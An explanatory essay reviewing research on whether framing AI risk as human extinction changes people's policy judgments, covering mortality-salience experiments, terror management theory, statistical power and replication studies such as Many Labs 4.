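# Does thinking about human extinction change how people judge AI policy?

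## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Extinction framing means presenting a danger as one that could end the human species. Writers have long framed nuclear war and asteroid strikes this way, and since 2023 it has become common in public debate about artificial intelligence. In May of that year, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment in public debate, the subject soon came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Psychologists and political scientists have since begun to measure how this framing affects people. Some expect it to distort people's judgment of AI policy, while others expect it to inform that judgment or leave it mostly unchanged.

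Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who takes extinction very seriously, raised an early version of the worry in a chapter on cognitive biases in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, had circulated since 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). The largest disasters in written history killed tens of millions of people. Yudkowsky wrote that much larger ones, and extinction above all, "seem to trigger a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. His explanation was that people evaluate descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction includes the death of one's family, friends and everyone in one's city, but people associate the phrase "end of the world" with novels, films and prophecy, where detailed predictions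 need no expertise and a sad ending is a matter of taste.

This claim is about detachment, which is nearly the opposite of panic. Yudkowsky called it anecdotal and said that an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk did not yet exist but should.

The same chapter covers scope neglect, a better-documented bias that is easy to confuse with the "different mode". Scope neglect means that people's concern levels off as the numbers grow. In one survey, people would pay $78 to save 20,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. In another, when the death rate from chlorinated water was 600 times higher, people would pay only four times as much to avoid it. The "different mode" would mean that people reason about extinction in a different way than they reason about a very large disaster, and scope neglect is not evidence of that.

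The experiments came about a decade later. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Their average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Indifference was evidently not the usual response, but more than one in five chose "not bad", so some people probably do hold the attitude Yudkowsky described.

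### Rival predictions

Detachment is one of several possible effects of talking about extinction. The most obvious alternative is alarm, where people who hear that AI could kill everyone come to see it as more dangerous and support strict rules. According to terror management theory, people hold off the fear of death by defending their culture's values and their own self-esteem, which suggests that they would instead become more loyal to their political side and judge AI policy by who proposes it. People might also become resigned, and see little point in regulating AI if they believe humanity is doomed. Another possibility is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI extinction risk lowers concern about AI's present harms. The editors of *Nature* argued roughly this in a 2023 editorial, which called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. Finally,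 reading a few paragraphs about extinction might change very little, because people's priorities are fairly fixed.

These predictions can be true at the same time. One person can be both alarmed and resigned, and different people can respond in opposite ways. If a message makes some readers stricter about AI and persuades as many others that regulation is pointless, average support for regulation can stay the same. An average change of zero therefore fits both the no-effect view and a mixture of two strong, opposing effects.

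### Five outcomes that debates run together

The predictions also concern at least five different outcomes, so "extinction talk works" and "extinction talk backfires" have no definite meaning until someone says which one they mean.

One kind of judgement is how likely people think AI is to cause problems and how much those problems concern them, which are separate questions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, first asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They then realised that the answers might mix likelihood with impact, so in later studies they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

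Support for a policy is another outcome, and belief in a danger does not determine it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill a city of one million, a comparison meant to bring out how much larger the stakes of extinction are. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% in the control group. But when the same people weighed extinction prevention against healthcare, education and other issues, they gave it practically no more priority than the control group did. Whether the comparison appears to have an effect therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

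Another outcome is people's wider political attitudes, such as patriotism or support for a favourite candidate. Terror management theory is most useful for this outcome. Hoes and Gilardi included something of this kind when they measured belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI.

Fatalism, the belief that a bad outcome cannot be averted and action is therefore pointless, differs from a high estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% but thinks a treaty would cut it to 5% is frightened but has high perceived efficacy, the belief that an action or policy would reduce the danger. Outright fatalism seems rare to begin with. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether humanity could do anything to lower the risk of extinction even slightly, 7.6% said no.

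The last outcome is action, such as signing a petition, donating, or spending an hour on a dull task. Climate research shows that messages can change other outcomes without increasing action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best of them strengthened climate beliefs by 2.3% and policy support by 2.6%. Arousing negative emotion raised people's willingness to share information by 12.1%. None of the 11 increased effort on a tree-planting task, and several reduced it. The task was optional and demanding. Participants had to search screens of numbers for particular combinations, according to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which describes the task for a 60-country sample. If the study had measured only willingness to share, arousing negative emotion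 would have looked clearly the most effective approach.

### When a change is a distortion

If people change their minds after reading about extinction, whether this is a mistake depends on what they read. In probability theory, the odds of a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and then learns of expert testimony that seems four times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 4 to 99, or a chance of about 3.9%, so the reader's estimate can almost quadruple without any error in reasoning.

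In mortality salience experiments, people think about their own death, usually by writing about it. They learn nothing about AI from this, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their view of AI policy should not change.

Most real messages lie in between. An article on AI extinction combines testimony, argument and dread, and a survey measures only their joint effect. Nobody can say how much a given article should change a given reader's judgment. A reader whose judgment doesn't change at all may also be making a mistake, and if Yudkowsky is right about detachment, that is the typical mistake. The evidence for distortion therefore has to be indirect, and three signs are worth looking for.

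The cleanest is a shift after a reminder that carries no information, as with the writing task.

We should also be suspicious when equivalent wordings produce different answers. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helps run the Forecasting Research Institute, described a survey of several hundred members of the public. They put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2%. When the researchers asked the same people again with a list of eight or ten reference probabilities for rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, though the list contained no news about AI. When the team removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose whatever was now the lowest, which may have been their way of saying "very unlikely". If so, their answers changed without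 a change of opinion. That is a problem for any study that reports a shift of a few percentage points, because the shift might not reflect a change of opinion either.

Wording does not always matter. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans one of two versions of articles about AI. The versions had the same substance, but one described AI in human terms ("how they think") and the other in mechanical terms. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the results favoured the conclusion that the versions had the same effect, and the result for the other was inconclusive. Neither version was about extinction, but the study gives an example of passing the test.

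The third sign is that the effect spreads to unrelated judgments. Someone who becomes worried about AI after reading an article may sensibly change their mind about chip exports. But if the article also makes them harsher towards a foreigner who criticises their country, the argument about AI cannot be the reason. It is sometimes hard to tell which judgments are related, so researchers do best to decide this before they see the data.

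Yudkowsky also warned against misusing such findings. He argued that almost any unwelcome truth resembles some known bias, so critics should look for factual errors before turning to psychology. The annual probability of an asteroid strike is a question for astronomers, even if a reviewer finds a novel about one hysterical. Likewise, proof that talking about extinction warps judgment would not change the probability of an AI catastrophe.

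### What a good test needs

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on AI existential risk, taken before and after the talk on March 11, 2026. A survey like this can show that answers changed, but it is much weaker evidence of why they changed, because the audience chose to come and there was no comparable group that stayed away. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who receives the message and who joins the control group, so the groups differ on average only in what the researchers gave them.

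A study also has to use its comparison group in the analysis. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned another 97 people to read a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic AI risk. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost confidence in safety testing, while their views on who is responsible for AI harms mostly stayed the same. But the reported test compares their answers only with their own earlier ones. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone answered them in the same order, so part of the drop in confidence could come from the questions.

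What the control group reads also matters. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, the control group saw no headlines, so a difference from it might reflect reading anything about AI. The study's other groups, which read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, help separate that effect from the effect of reading about extinction. In the 60-country climate study, the control group read a literary passage.

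Random assignment does not remove demand effects, which are changes in answers that occur because participants guess what the researcher expects. Someone who has just read five headlines about AI doom can guess what answer the researcher expects to a question about it. Control participants get no such hint, so any change caused by guessing looks like an effect of the message. Measuring behaviour that takes effort partly addresses this, because few people will search screens of numbers just to please a researcher.

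Researchers who preregister a study publicly fix their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three studies. Even if none were true, tests at the usual 5% level would be expected to produce three or four significant results, and without preregistration a researcher could report only those. Preregistration makes the total number of hypotheses public, so researchers can correct for it. One of Hoes and Gilardi's results had a p-value of 0.04 before the correction and 0.25 after.

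Effect size, written d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. In the experiment by Coleman and colleagues, the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64 on a priority scale from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of nearly 1.5, so d was 0.07. Psychologists by convention call a d of 0.2 small. At that size, the average person in the treated group scores higher than about 58% of the control group.

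Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that is really there. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample.

| True effect (d) | People needed per group |
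|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |

An experiment with 20 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or more, which would be enormous for a few minutes of reading or writing. If the true effect is 0.2, such a study has roughly a one in ten chance of a significant result. With so few people, an estimate must be at least 0.64 in size to be significant. A literature made up mainly of significant results from small studies will therefore contain estimates several times too large.

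The same arithmetic applies to null results. With about 500 people per group, Coleman and colleagues could reliably detect an effect of about 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval around their estimate of 0.07 runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.19. That excludes a large effect on priorities but not a small one, which could still matter in a close vote. They would have needed about 3,200 people per group to reliably detect a true effect of 0.07.

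## Reminders of one's own death: the theory and the original experiments

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which people think about their own death and then judge something unrelated to it. The early experiments didn't involve AI or human extinction, but they are the cleanest test of whether thinking about death distorts judgment. Terror management theory offers a detailed explanation of their results and has implications for politics.

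### How the theory works

The American social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon published the theory in 1986, building on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Humans try to stay alive, as other animals do, but they also know that they will die and that it could happen at any time. According to the theory, this knowledge would terrify people if culture did not protect them from it through two buffers.

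One buffer is a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs about what the world is like and how a person should live. It makes life seem orderly and meaningful, and it offers a way to outlast death. For religious believers this can be an afterlife. Other people rely on symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through something that outlasts them, such as a nation, a family or their work. The other buffer is self-esteem, which in this theory means believing that one is living up to the worldview's standards. The buffers work together, so someone who believes their nation will endure but feels like a traitor to it gets little comfort from that belief.

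People can't check a worldview by observation, so they rely on others to agree with it. Praise for their values makes those values seem more secure, while someone who violates or attacks the values raises the possibility that they are wrong. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) argued in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* that people would usually rather see the offender as evil than consider that possibility.

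If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, people who have just thought about death should need it more. The main prediction is that they will judge those who uphold their values more favourably and those who attack those values more harshly, which psychologists call worldview defence. Testing for both effects helps rule out a bad mood as the cause, since it could explain harsher judgments of critics but not warmer judgments of supporters. Because each person has their own version of the surrounding culture's worldview, the same reminder should lead different people to defend different things.

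### Why timing matters

In the 1990s the theory's proponents added an account of how people respond in the minutes after a reminder of death. According to *Proximal and Distal Defense*, people who are consciously thinking about death deal with the thought directly, either by trying to get it out of their minds or by adjusting their beliefs so that death seems many years away. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* (Menzies and Menzies, 2020) gives examples from the pandemic, such as turning off a report on the death toll, deciding that one isn't in a high-risk group, or taking practical precautions like wiping down surfaces at home.

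Worldview defence happens later, when people have stopped thinking about death but the idea still comes to mind easily. Researchers call this ease death-thought accessibility and measure it by asking people to complete word fragments. For example, COFF_ _ can become "coffee" or "coffin", and people who write more death-related words have higher accessibility. According to the theory, people in this state strengthen their worldview and self-esteem without knowing why, and accessibility then returns to normal.

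If worldview defence depends on death thoughts outside awareness, as this account holds, researchers should be able to skip the conscious stage and trigger it by flashing death-related words too briefly for anyone to notice. *Subliminal Exposure to Death-Related Stimuli Increases Defense of the Cultural Worldview* reports an experiment that tested this. The flashed words and the ordinary writing task both made people more favourable to those who praised their worldview and less favourable to those who challenged it.

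### The standard procedure

A typical experiment begins with a cover story, usually that the study is about personality and opinions. Participants fill in personality questionnaires, which serve mainly to make the story believable. Half the participants then answer two questions about death. In *Deliver Us From Evil* (Landau, Solomon and colleagues, 2004), one question asks for "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you", and the other asks what will happen to their bodies as they die and afterwards.

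The control group answers matching questions about another topic, which may be neutral, such as food or watching television, or unpleasant, such as an upcoming exam or a painful dental treatment. Dental pain is a better comparison than a neutral topic because a difference between the groups is then more likely to come from thinking about death in particular than from thinking about something unpleasant.

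Participants then typically fill in a mood questionnaire and read a short literary passage. This delay gives conscious thoughts of death time to fade. Next, participants complete the measure that the researchers care about, such as a rating of an essay and its author. Before explaining the real purpose of the study, the researchers may ask participants whether they suspected anything.

The mood questionnaire usually shows little or no difference between the groups. Proponents count this in the theory's favour, since it suggests that something other than a bad mood explains the results. But one might expect a theory about terror to predict some anxiety. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggested that people's defences might work so quickly that they never feel the anxiety. That could be right, but people would also feel no anxiety if the writing task had little effect on them.

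### The first experiments

Rosenblatt and colleagues began with 22 municipal court judges. Each judge read a realistic case file about a woman accused of prostitution and set her bond, the money a defendant puts up to stay out of jail before trial. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average bond of $455, compared with $50 for judges who had no writing task.

The researchers then ran five more experiments with students, using the same case:

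| Participants | Average bond after death reminder | Average bond in control group |
|---|---|---|
| 22 judges | $455 | $50 |
| 51 students with strong views on prostitution | $283 | $132 |
| 32 students | $438 | $134 |
| 83 students | $538 | $102 |
| 36 students | $474 | $220 (wrote about food), $290 (wrote nothing) |
| 34 students | $400 | $100 |

The later experiments tested other explanations. In the second, the researchers had measured 78 students' attitudes to prostitution and compared the most and least disapproving thirds. The reminder raised the average bond from $78 to $414 among the most disapproving students but made almost no difference among the least disapproving, as the theory predicts for people who don't see prostitution as a violation of their values. The reminder did not worsen the students' ratings of the experimenter, so it had not simply made them hostile.

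The third experiment tested the favourable half of the prediction. Students recommended a reward for a woman who had reported a violent mugger to the police despite being afraid of him, averaging $3,476 after the death reminder and $1,112 in the control group. In the fifth, the researchers recorded pulse and skin resistance and found no sign that the death questions had caused physical arousal. The last replaced the writing task with a questionnaire about fear of death and got the same result.

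These experiments were careful, but there are reasons to be wary of them. With 11 judges in each group, an effect had to reach a d of about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the judges' result was about 0.92. In the fourth experiment d was about 2.4, larger than the difference in height between men and women. It is hard to believe that two short written answers could have such an effect. The fourth experiment also fits the theory less well than the second, because even the students with relatively favourable attitudes to prostitution set much higher bonds after the reminder ($454, against $98 without it). However, the researchers noted that these students were somewhat more disapproving overall than those in the second experiment.

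*Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990) studied group loyalty instead of crime. In one experiment, 46 Christian students rated two other students, one apparently Christian and one apparently Jewish. The control group rated the two about equally. Participants who had been reminded of death liked the Christian student more and the Jewish student less.

Another of their experiments is closer to politics. They gave 151 American students an interview about the political system of the United States. One version was broadly positive and one was mixed. The third was extremely hostile, and ended by calling for the violent overthrow of the government with help from foreign powers. Students then rated the speaker on three nine-point questions about liking, for a total between 3 and 27:

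| Interview | Liking after death reminder | Liking in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the US | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| Mixed | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Hostile to the US | 9.4 | 13.6 |

The gap between the ratings of the patriot and the revolutionary was less than one point in the control group and more than eight points after the reminder. Agreement with the speaker followed a similar pattern. Neither result depended on whether the researchers introduced the speaker as a Nobel Prize-winning Harvard professor or as the president of the American Communist Party. The control group's ratings are strange, since one would expect most Americans to prefer the patriot by a wide margin even without a reminder of death.

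In 1994 Greenberg and four co-authors published a version with essays, which became a standard example of the method. American participants thought about their own death or a control topic, then rated the writer of a pro-American essay and the writer of an anti-American one. Their preference for the pro-American writer, which was the measure of worldview defence, was stronger after the death reminder. In the same paper, the effect appeared most consistently when a delay separated the reminder from the ratings, which supported the two-stage account. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) later reported a failure to replicate this study.

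### Support for George W. Bush

The theory had an obvious political application after the attacks of September 11, 2001. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from around 50% to almost 90% within days, according to Landau and colleagues. Polls alone can't show that fear of death caused the rise, because the attacks also gave people new information, including a reason to want a strong response. The researchers therefore tested the question in laboratory experiments.

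In October 2003, 97 students at Rutgers University wrote about either death or watching television, then read a short statement praising Bush and his policies on terrorism and Iraq. On average, students who wrote about death agreed with the statement (4.16 on a five-point scale), while those who wrote about television disagreed (2.09). A few months later, an experiment with 74 students replaced television with an upcoming exam and added a group that wrote about September 11. Writing about the attacks increased support for Bush about as much as writing about death did.

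A further experiment tested whether the attacks bring death to mind. A computer flashed "911", "WTC" or "573", the local telephone area code, for less than three hundredths of a second. Students then completed word fragments, six of which could become death-related words. Those shown "911" produced an average of 2.07 death-related words and those shown "WTC" produced 1.80, compared with 1.25 for those shown the area code.

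The last experiment took place in May 2004, during the presidential campaign. The researchers asked 157 students in the Brooklyn College cafeteria to write about death or intense pain, then to rate either Bush or John Kerry, his Democratic opponent. Kerry received higher ratings than Bush among students who had written about pain, but those who had written about death rated Bush higher and said they were more likely to vote for him. Kerry's ratings were lower in the death group than in the pain group, so death reminders had not made every potential leader more attractive.

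The 2003 result with the Rutgers students corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 2.2, meaning that the average student who wrote about death supported Bush more than roughly 98% of those who wrote about television did. If the effect were real and this large, it would have alarming implications for election campaigns. But an estimate this large also makes other explanations, such as a flaw in the sample or the procedure, worth taking seriously.

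There is also a question about why Bush benefited. Landau and colleagues pointed out that Bush was the sitting president, had a charismatic style and favoured aggressive military action, and that their experiments could not separate these. Earlier work with invented candidates pointed to charisma. Newswise, a press-release service, reported that votes for a charismatic candidate rose by almost 800% after a death reminder, while votes for two less charismatic candidates did not rise. (An increase of that size is only possible if very few people in the control group chose the charismatic candidate.)

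### Defending one's politics or moving to the right

These findings fit two accounts of how death reminders affect politics. The worldview-defence hypothesis is that the reminders make people commit more strongly to the politics they already have, so liberals become more liberal and conservatives more conservative. The conservative-shift hypothesis is that the reminders move everyone to the right. Both predict that conservatives will become more conservative, so only the responses of people on the left can distinguish the two hypotheses.

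The Bush experiments seem to support the idea that death reminders move people to the right, because the students leaned liberal and still moved towards a Republican president. But the reminders did not change where students placed themselves on a scale from very conservative to very liberal, though Landau and colleagues cautioned that this single question might have been too crude to pick up a change. *The effects of mortality salience on political preferences*, by Kosloff, Greenberg and colleagues, reports a result that fits worldview defence better. Liberal and conservative participants rated two invented candidates for governor who differed in both politics and charisma. After a death reminder, participants liked a charismatic candidate more only if the candidate shared their politics, and they liked candidates from the other side less.

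Burke, Kosloff and Landau (2013), in *Death Goes to the Polls*, tried to settle the matter with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of the results of many studies. They expressed effects as r, the correlation between being in the death-reminder group and giving the predicted kind of answer. An r can be converted into the d of the previous section with the formula

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which assumes groups of equal size. The overall effect of death reminders on political attitudes was r = 0.50, or a d of about 1.15. For worldview defence r was 0.35 (d of about 0.75), and for the conservative shift it was 0.22 (d of about 0.45). The difference between these last two was not statistically significant, so the evidence did not pick a winner. Burke and colleagues suggested that circumstances decide which of them occurs, for instance whether political values are already on people's minds.

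An earlier and much broader meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) reviewed 164 articles containing 277 experiments on death reminders, covering many outcomes besides politics. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) gives that meta-analysis's overall result as r = 0.35, or a d of about 0.75. At that size, the average person who has thought about death shows more of the predicted response than about 77% of the control group. An experiment would need about 28 people per group to detect such an effect reliably, so the small samples of the early experiments looked more reasonable then than they do now.

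A reader in 2013 had good reason to believe the basic claim, because hundreds of experiments supported it and the average effect was far above what psychologists consider small. In 2020, Menzies and Menzies still cited the 2010 review as finding little evidence of publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null results. But problems in the original studies carry over into a meta-analysis, and later replication attempts have cast doubt on how large these effects are and whether they exist.

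### What the theory would predict for AI policy

Even if the theory is right, it contains nothing specific about AI, so any prediction about AI policy requires an assumption about how that policy relates to a person's worldview. This assumption is sometimes easy to make.

A charismatic Democratic governor might propose that companies need a licence to train the largest AI models. If the results of Kosloff and colleagues carry over from candidates to their policies, a death reminder should make Democrats support the licence more and Republicans oppose it more. Average support might not change, so a researcher would have to measure the effect in each party separately.

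The theory also makes a fairly clear prediction about national loyalty. After a death reminder, Americans should respond more warmly to someone who praises their country's achievements in AI, and more coldly to someone who calls it reckless. The reminder could therefore reduce support for a treaty if its advocates present it as a restraint on American misconduct, but increase support if they present it as an example of American leadership.

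If the results of the bond experiments also apply to AI policy, people who have thought about their own death should recommend a larger fine for an AI company that deceived its regulator, and a larger reward for an employee who took a risk to expose the deception. The effect on the fine should appear mainly among people who think the deception was wrong.

The theory is much less helpful for predicting whether people would want stricter or looser rules on AI in general, which is the question that matters most here. Defending a worldview might lead someone who sees technological progress as humanity's great achievement to oppose restrictions, but lead someone who values caution or human control to demand them. Environmental research shows a similar dependence on values. Nordmo and Norman (2016), in *Perceived Mortality and Perceived Morality*, summarised studies in which death reminders increased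 support for environmental protection only when people already held pro-environmental values or when their surroundings made those values prominent.

The effect of a death reminder is even harder to predict when people value both progress and caution, as many do. Jonas, Martens and colleagues (2008) acknowledged this difficulty in *Focus Theory of Normative Conduct and Terror Management Theory*, noting that cultures often hold contradictory standards. If people act on whichever value is most on their minds, an article about AI could push readers either way depending on which values it brings up.

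The conservative-shift hypothesis also doesn't predict whether reminders of death would make people favor more or less regulation of AI. People who move to the right might oppose regulating business, but they might also support tight controls on exporting AI chips to a rival country.

The theory has no single prediction about how people judge the risk itself, either. Right after reading that AI could kill everyone, a reader might decide that this is centuries away, or stop thinking about it. This would resemble the detachment that Yudkowsky described, but with a different cause. However, Menzies and Menzies also list taking precautions as a response at this stage, and for AI the obvious precaution is to support safety rules. Resignation doesn't clearly fit either stage. Extinction adds a further complication because, unlike one's own death, it would destroy the nations, families and works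 through which people hope to live on.

Careful discussion of a policy may weaken even the effects that the theory does predict. Landau and colleagues cited earlier research in which telling people to think rationally reduced the influence of death reminders. Death reminders may therefore have less effect on someone who weighs the costs of a licensing scheme point by point than on someone who reacts quickly to a politician.

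This flexibility makes it easy to explain a result after the fact. In one of the 1990 experiments, which analysed data from 156 students, death reminders made only those who scored high on a test of authoritarianism harsher towards a partner who disagreed with them. Greenberg and colleagues suggested that the other students may have valued tolerance, and so defended their worldview by not becoming harsher. That may be true, but the same reasoning could explain almost any answer about AI policy as a defence of some worldview. To rule this out, researchers would need to record each participant's values and political party before the reminder, and preregister which answers would count against the theory.

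## Reminders of one's own death: the replication record

By the mid-2010s, terror management theory had hundreds of supporting experiments with an average effect (d) of about 0.75, but hardly anyone had repeated those experiments with a preregistered plan. More meta-analyses could not settle whether the effect was real, because researchers who found no effect may never have published those results. Several teams therefore ran new, larger experiments.

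### Many Labs 4

Klein and colleagues set out to learn whether replications fail because the people who run them lack the original researchers' expertise, rather than to test the theory. They needed a finding that was probably real but might depend on such expertise, and experts who would help them. They chose the 1994 experiment by Greenberg and his co-authors, which used essays for and against America.

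Twenty-one American labs were randomly assigned to work alone or with expert advice. The labs working alone knew which study to replicate but had to design their own version. The others all followed one procedure, which Klein and colleagues had built from the original article and a long exchange with several of its authors. If expertise mattered, the labs with advice should have found a larger effect.

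Neither set of labs found an effect. The 2019 preprint by Klein and colleagues covered all 21 labs and 2,220 participants. Their 2022 version covered 17 labs and 1,550 participants, because they left out the smallest labs and the data that some labs had collected before the preregistration date. The overall estimate was a Hedges' g of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. (Hedges' g is d with a small correction and can be read in the same way.) The top of that interval is less than a quarter of the average effect in the older literature.

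The project therefore couldn't determine whether expert advice improves replication, because the effect didn't appear. Klein and colleagues concluded that either the original finding was a false positive or the effect depends on conditions that no longer exist or that nobody fully understands.

The timing may have been one such condition. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study then. The concern is reasonable, because an essay praising America may have meant something different to students during those months. But if a heated election can eliminate the effect, the theory is a poor guide to how people respond to political messages during such an election.

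### Which labs should count?

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, published a stronger objection in 2020. They argued that Klein and colleagues had not followed their own preregistered plan, which in their reading required at least 40 participants in each group, or 80 per lab. They reanalysed the data from only the labs that met this standard and found a significant effect in the same direction as the original study.

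Researchers also disagreed about which participants to include. The original authors had advised that the effect might appear only among white participants born in the United States, or only among those who also identified strongly with the country. This follows from the theory, since a person who doesn't care about America has no reason to defend it. But each restriction shrinks the sample and gives researchers another choice they could make after seeing the results.

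Julia Haaf, Suzanne Hoogeveen and three colleagues responded by running every version of the analysis that anyone had proposed, which Haaf described as an attempt at conciliation. They combined the rules about participants, lab size, expert advice and timing in every possible way, which produced 45 different data sets. The final report is *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues.

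For each data set they calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are under one statistical model than under another. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means that the data are ten times as probable under a model in which death reminders do nothing as under one in which they have a positive effect of the same size in every lab. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence. The table shows seven of the data sets.

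| Data included | Participants | Bayes factor for no effect | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis by Klein and colleagues | 1,544 | 5.4 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
| Larger labs with expert advice (Chatard's choice) | 699 | 2.2 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) |
| The same, white and US-born only | 378 | 0.95 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) |
| The same, and strongly American in identity | 225 | 0.79 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) |
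| All labs, all complete data | 2,211 | 10.3 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| All labs, white and US-born only | 983 | 14.0 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.12) |
| All labs, and strongly American in identity | 272 | 2.8 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) |

Under Chatard's choice of labs, the estimate rises from 0.08 to 0.18 as the sample comes closer to the people whom the theory describes. Supporters of the theory could fairly cite that pattern, but it rests on very few people. Adding the 47 people who are in the strictest sample in the last row but not in the strictest sample under Chatard's rule cuts the estimate from 0.18 to 0.05. An experiment with 225 participants can reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 or more, so this sample can neither confirm nor rule out a small effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues concluded that there was too little data at that point.

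Only two of the 45 data sets favoured an effect, with Bayes factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and each included less than half of the participants. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect, so the team repeated the analyses assuming larger and smaller effects. Of the resulting 180 analyses, 12 favoured an effect.

The labs' results also varied no more than chance would produce. This counts against the idea that the effect exists but depends on local conditions or the experimenter's skill, because some labs should then have found it and others not.

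An early version of the reanalysis, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), put the overall effect between 0.03 and 0.18 and called the whole field "uninformative" on that basis. Sample sizes support that judgment for the older experiments. If the true effect is 0.18, an experiment needs about 485 people per group to detect it reliably, far more than those experiments had.

### Patriotism and democratic values

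Many Labs 4 tested one measure in one country. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments with a wider range of outcomes. In the first, 101 psychology students in Norway wrote about either death or toothache and later rated essays for and against their country.

Participants also rated two essays about security policy after the terrorist attack in Norway four years earlier. One essay defended open debate, social integration and democratic rights, while the other called for censorship and surveillance. Sætrevik and Sjåstad added the essays because patriotism is an ambiguous measure. Someone who feels threatened might become more patriotic out of hostility to outsiders rather than a need to defend a worldview. In Norway, democratic rights are a mainstream value that doesn't involve hostility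 to anyone, so the theory predicts that thinking about death will strengthen support for them too.

Writing about death didn't strengthen students' preference for either the patriotic or the democratic essay. On a nine-point scale, students who had written about death preferred the patriotic essay by 2.3 points, and those who had written about toothache preferred it by 2.4. For the democratic essay, the gaps were 3.1 and 2.9, not a significant difference. With about 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed anything smaller than a medium-sized effect, but it had more than enough power to detect the effect size of 0.75 reported in the older literature.

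The second experiment was much larger, with 784 Americans recruited online in July 2019. Participants wrote about death or toothache, filled in a 20-item mood questionnaire as a delay, and rated the traditional essays for and against the United States. Those who wrote about death preferred the patriotic essay by 1.15 points, compared with 1.17 for those who wrote about toothache. Death reminders did not make people identify more strongly as Americans either. An experiment of this size can reliably detect an effect of 0.2.

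The online participants earned only 50 cents, but they seem to have taken the task seriously. Sætrevik and Sjåstad read all the answers and judged 98% of them relevant. The Norwegian students, who took part in a laboratory, gave similar results, so low effort online probably doesn't explain the null result.

Participants also said how they would divide a lottery prize of about a million dollars. In Norway, those who had thought about death would have given 23.1% of it to friends and charities, against 16.9% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. In the American experiment, the death group was significantly less generous than the control group. Either small study could have misled a researcher who ran it alone, because the theory could explain greater generosity as a wish to be remembered by people outside the family and less generosity as loyalty to the family.

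Other replications had similar results. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, tested 128 people and failed to reproduce a finding that death reminders make people more favorable to an essay about how humans differ from animals. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, also reported null results. *Defending one’s worldviews under mortality salience* describes three experiments, the largest with 1,356 participants. None found a significant effect, and the pooled estimate was 0.09, just short of significance (p = 0.058).

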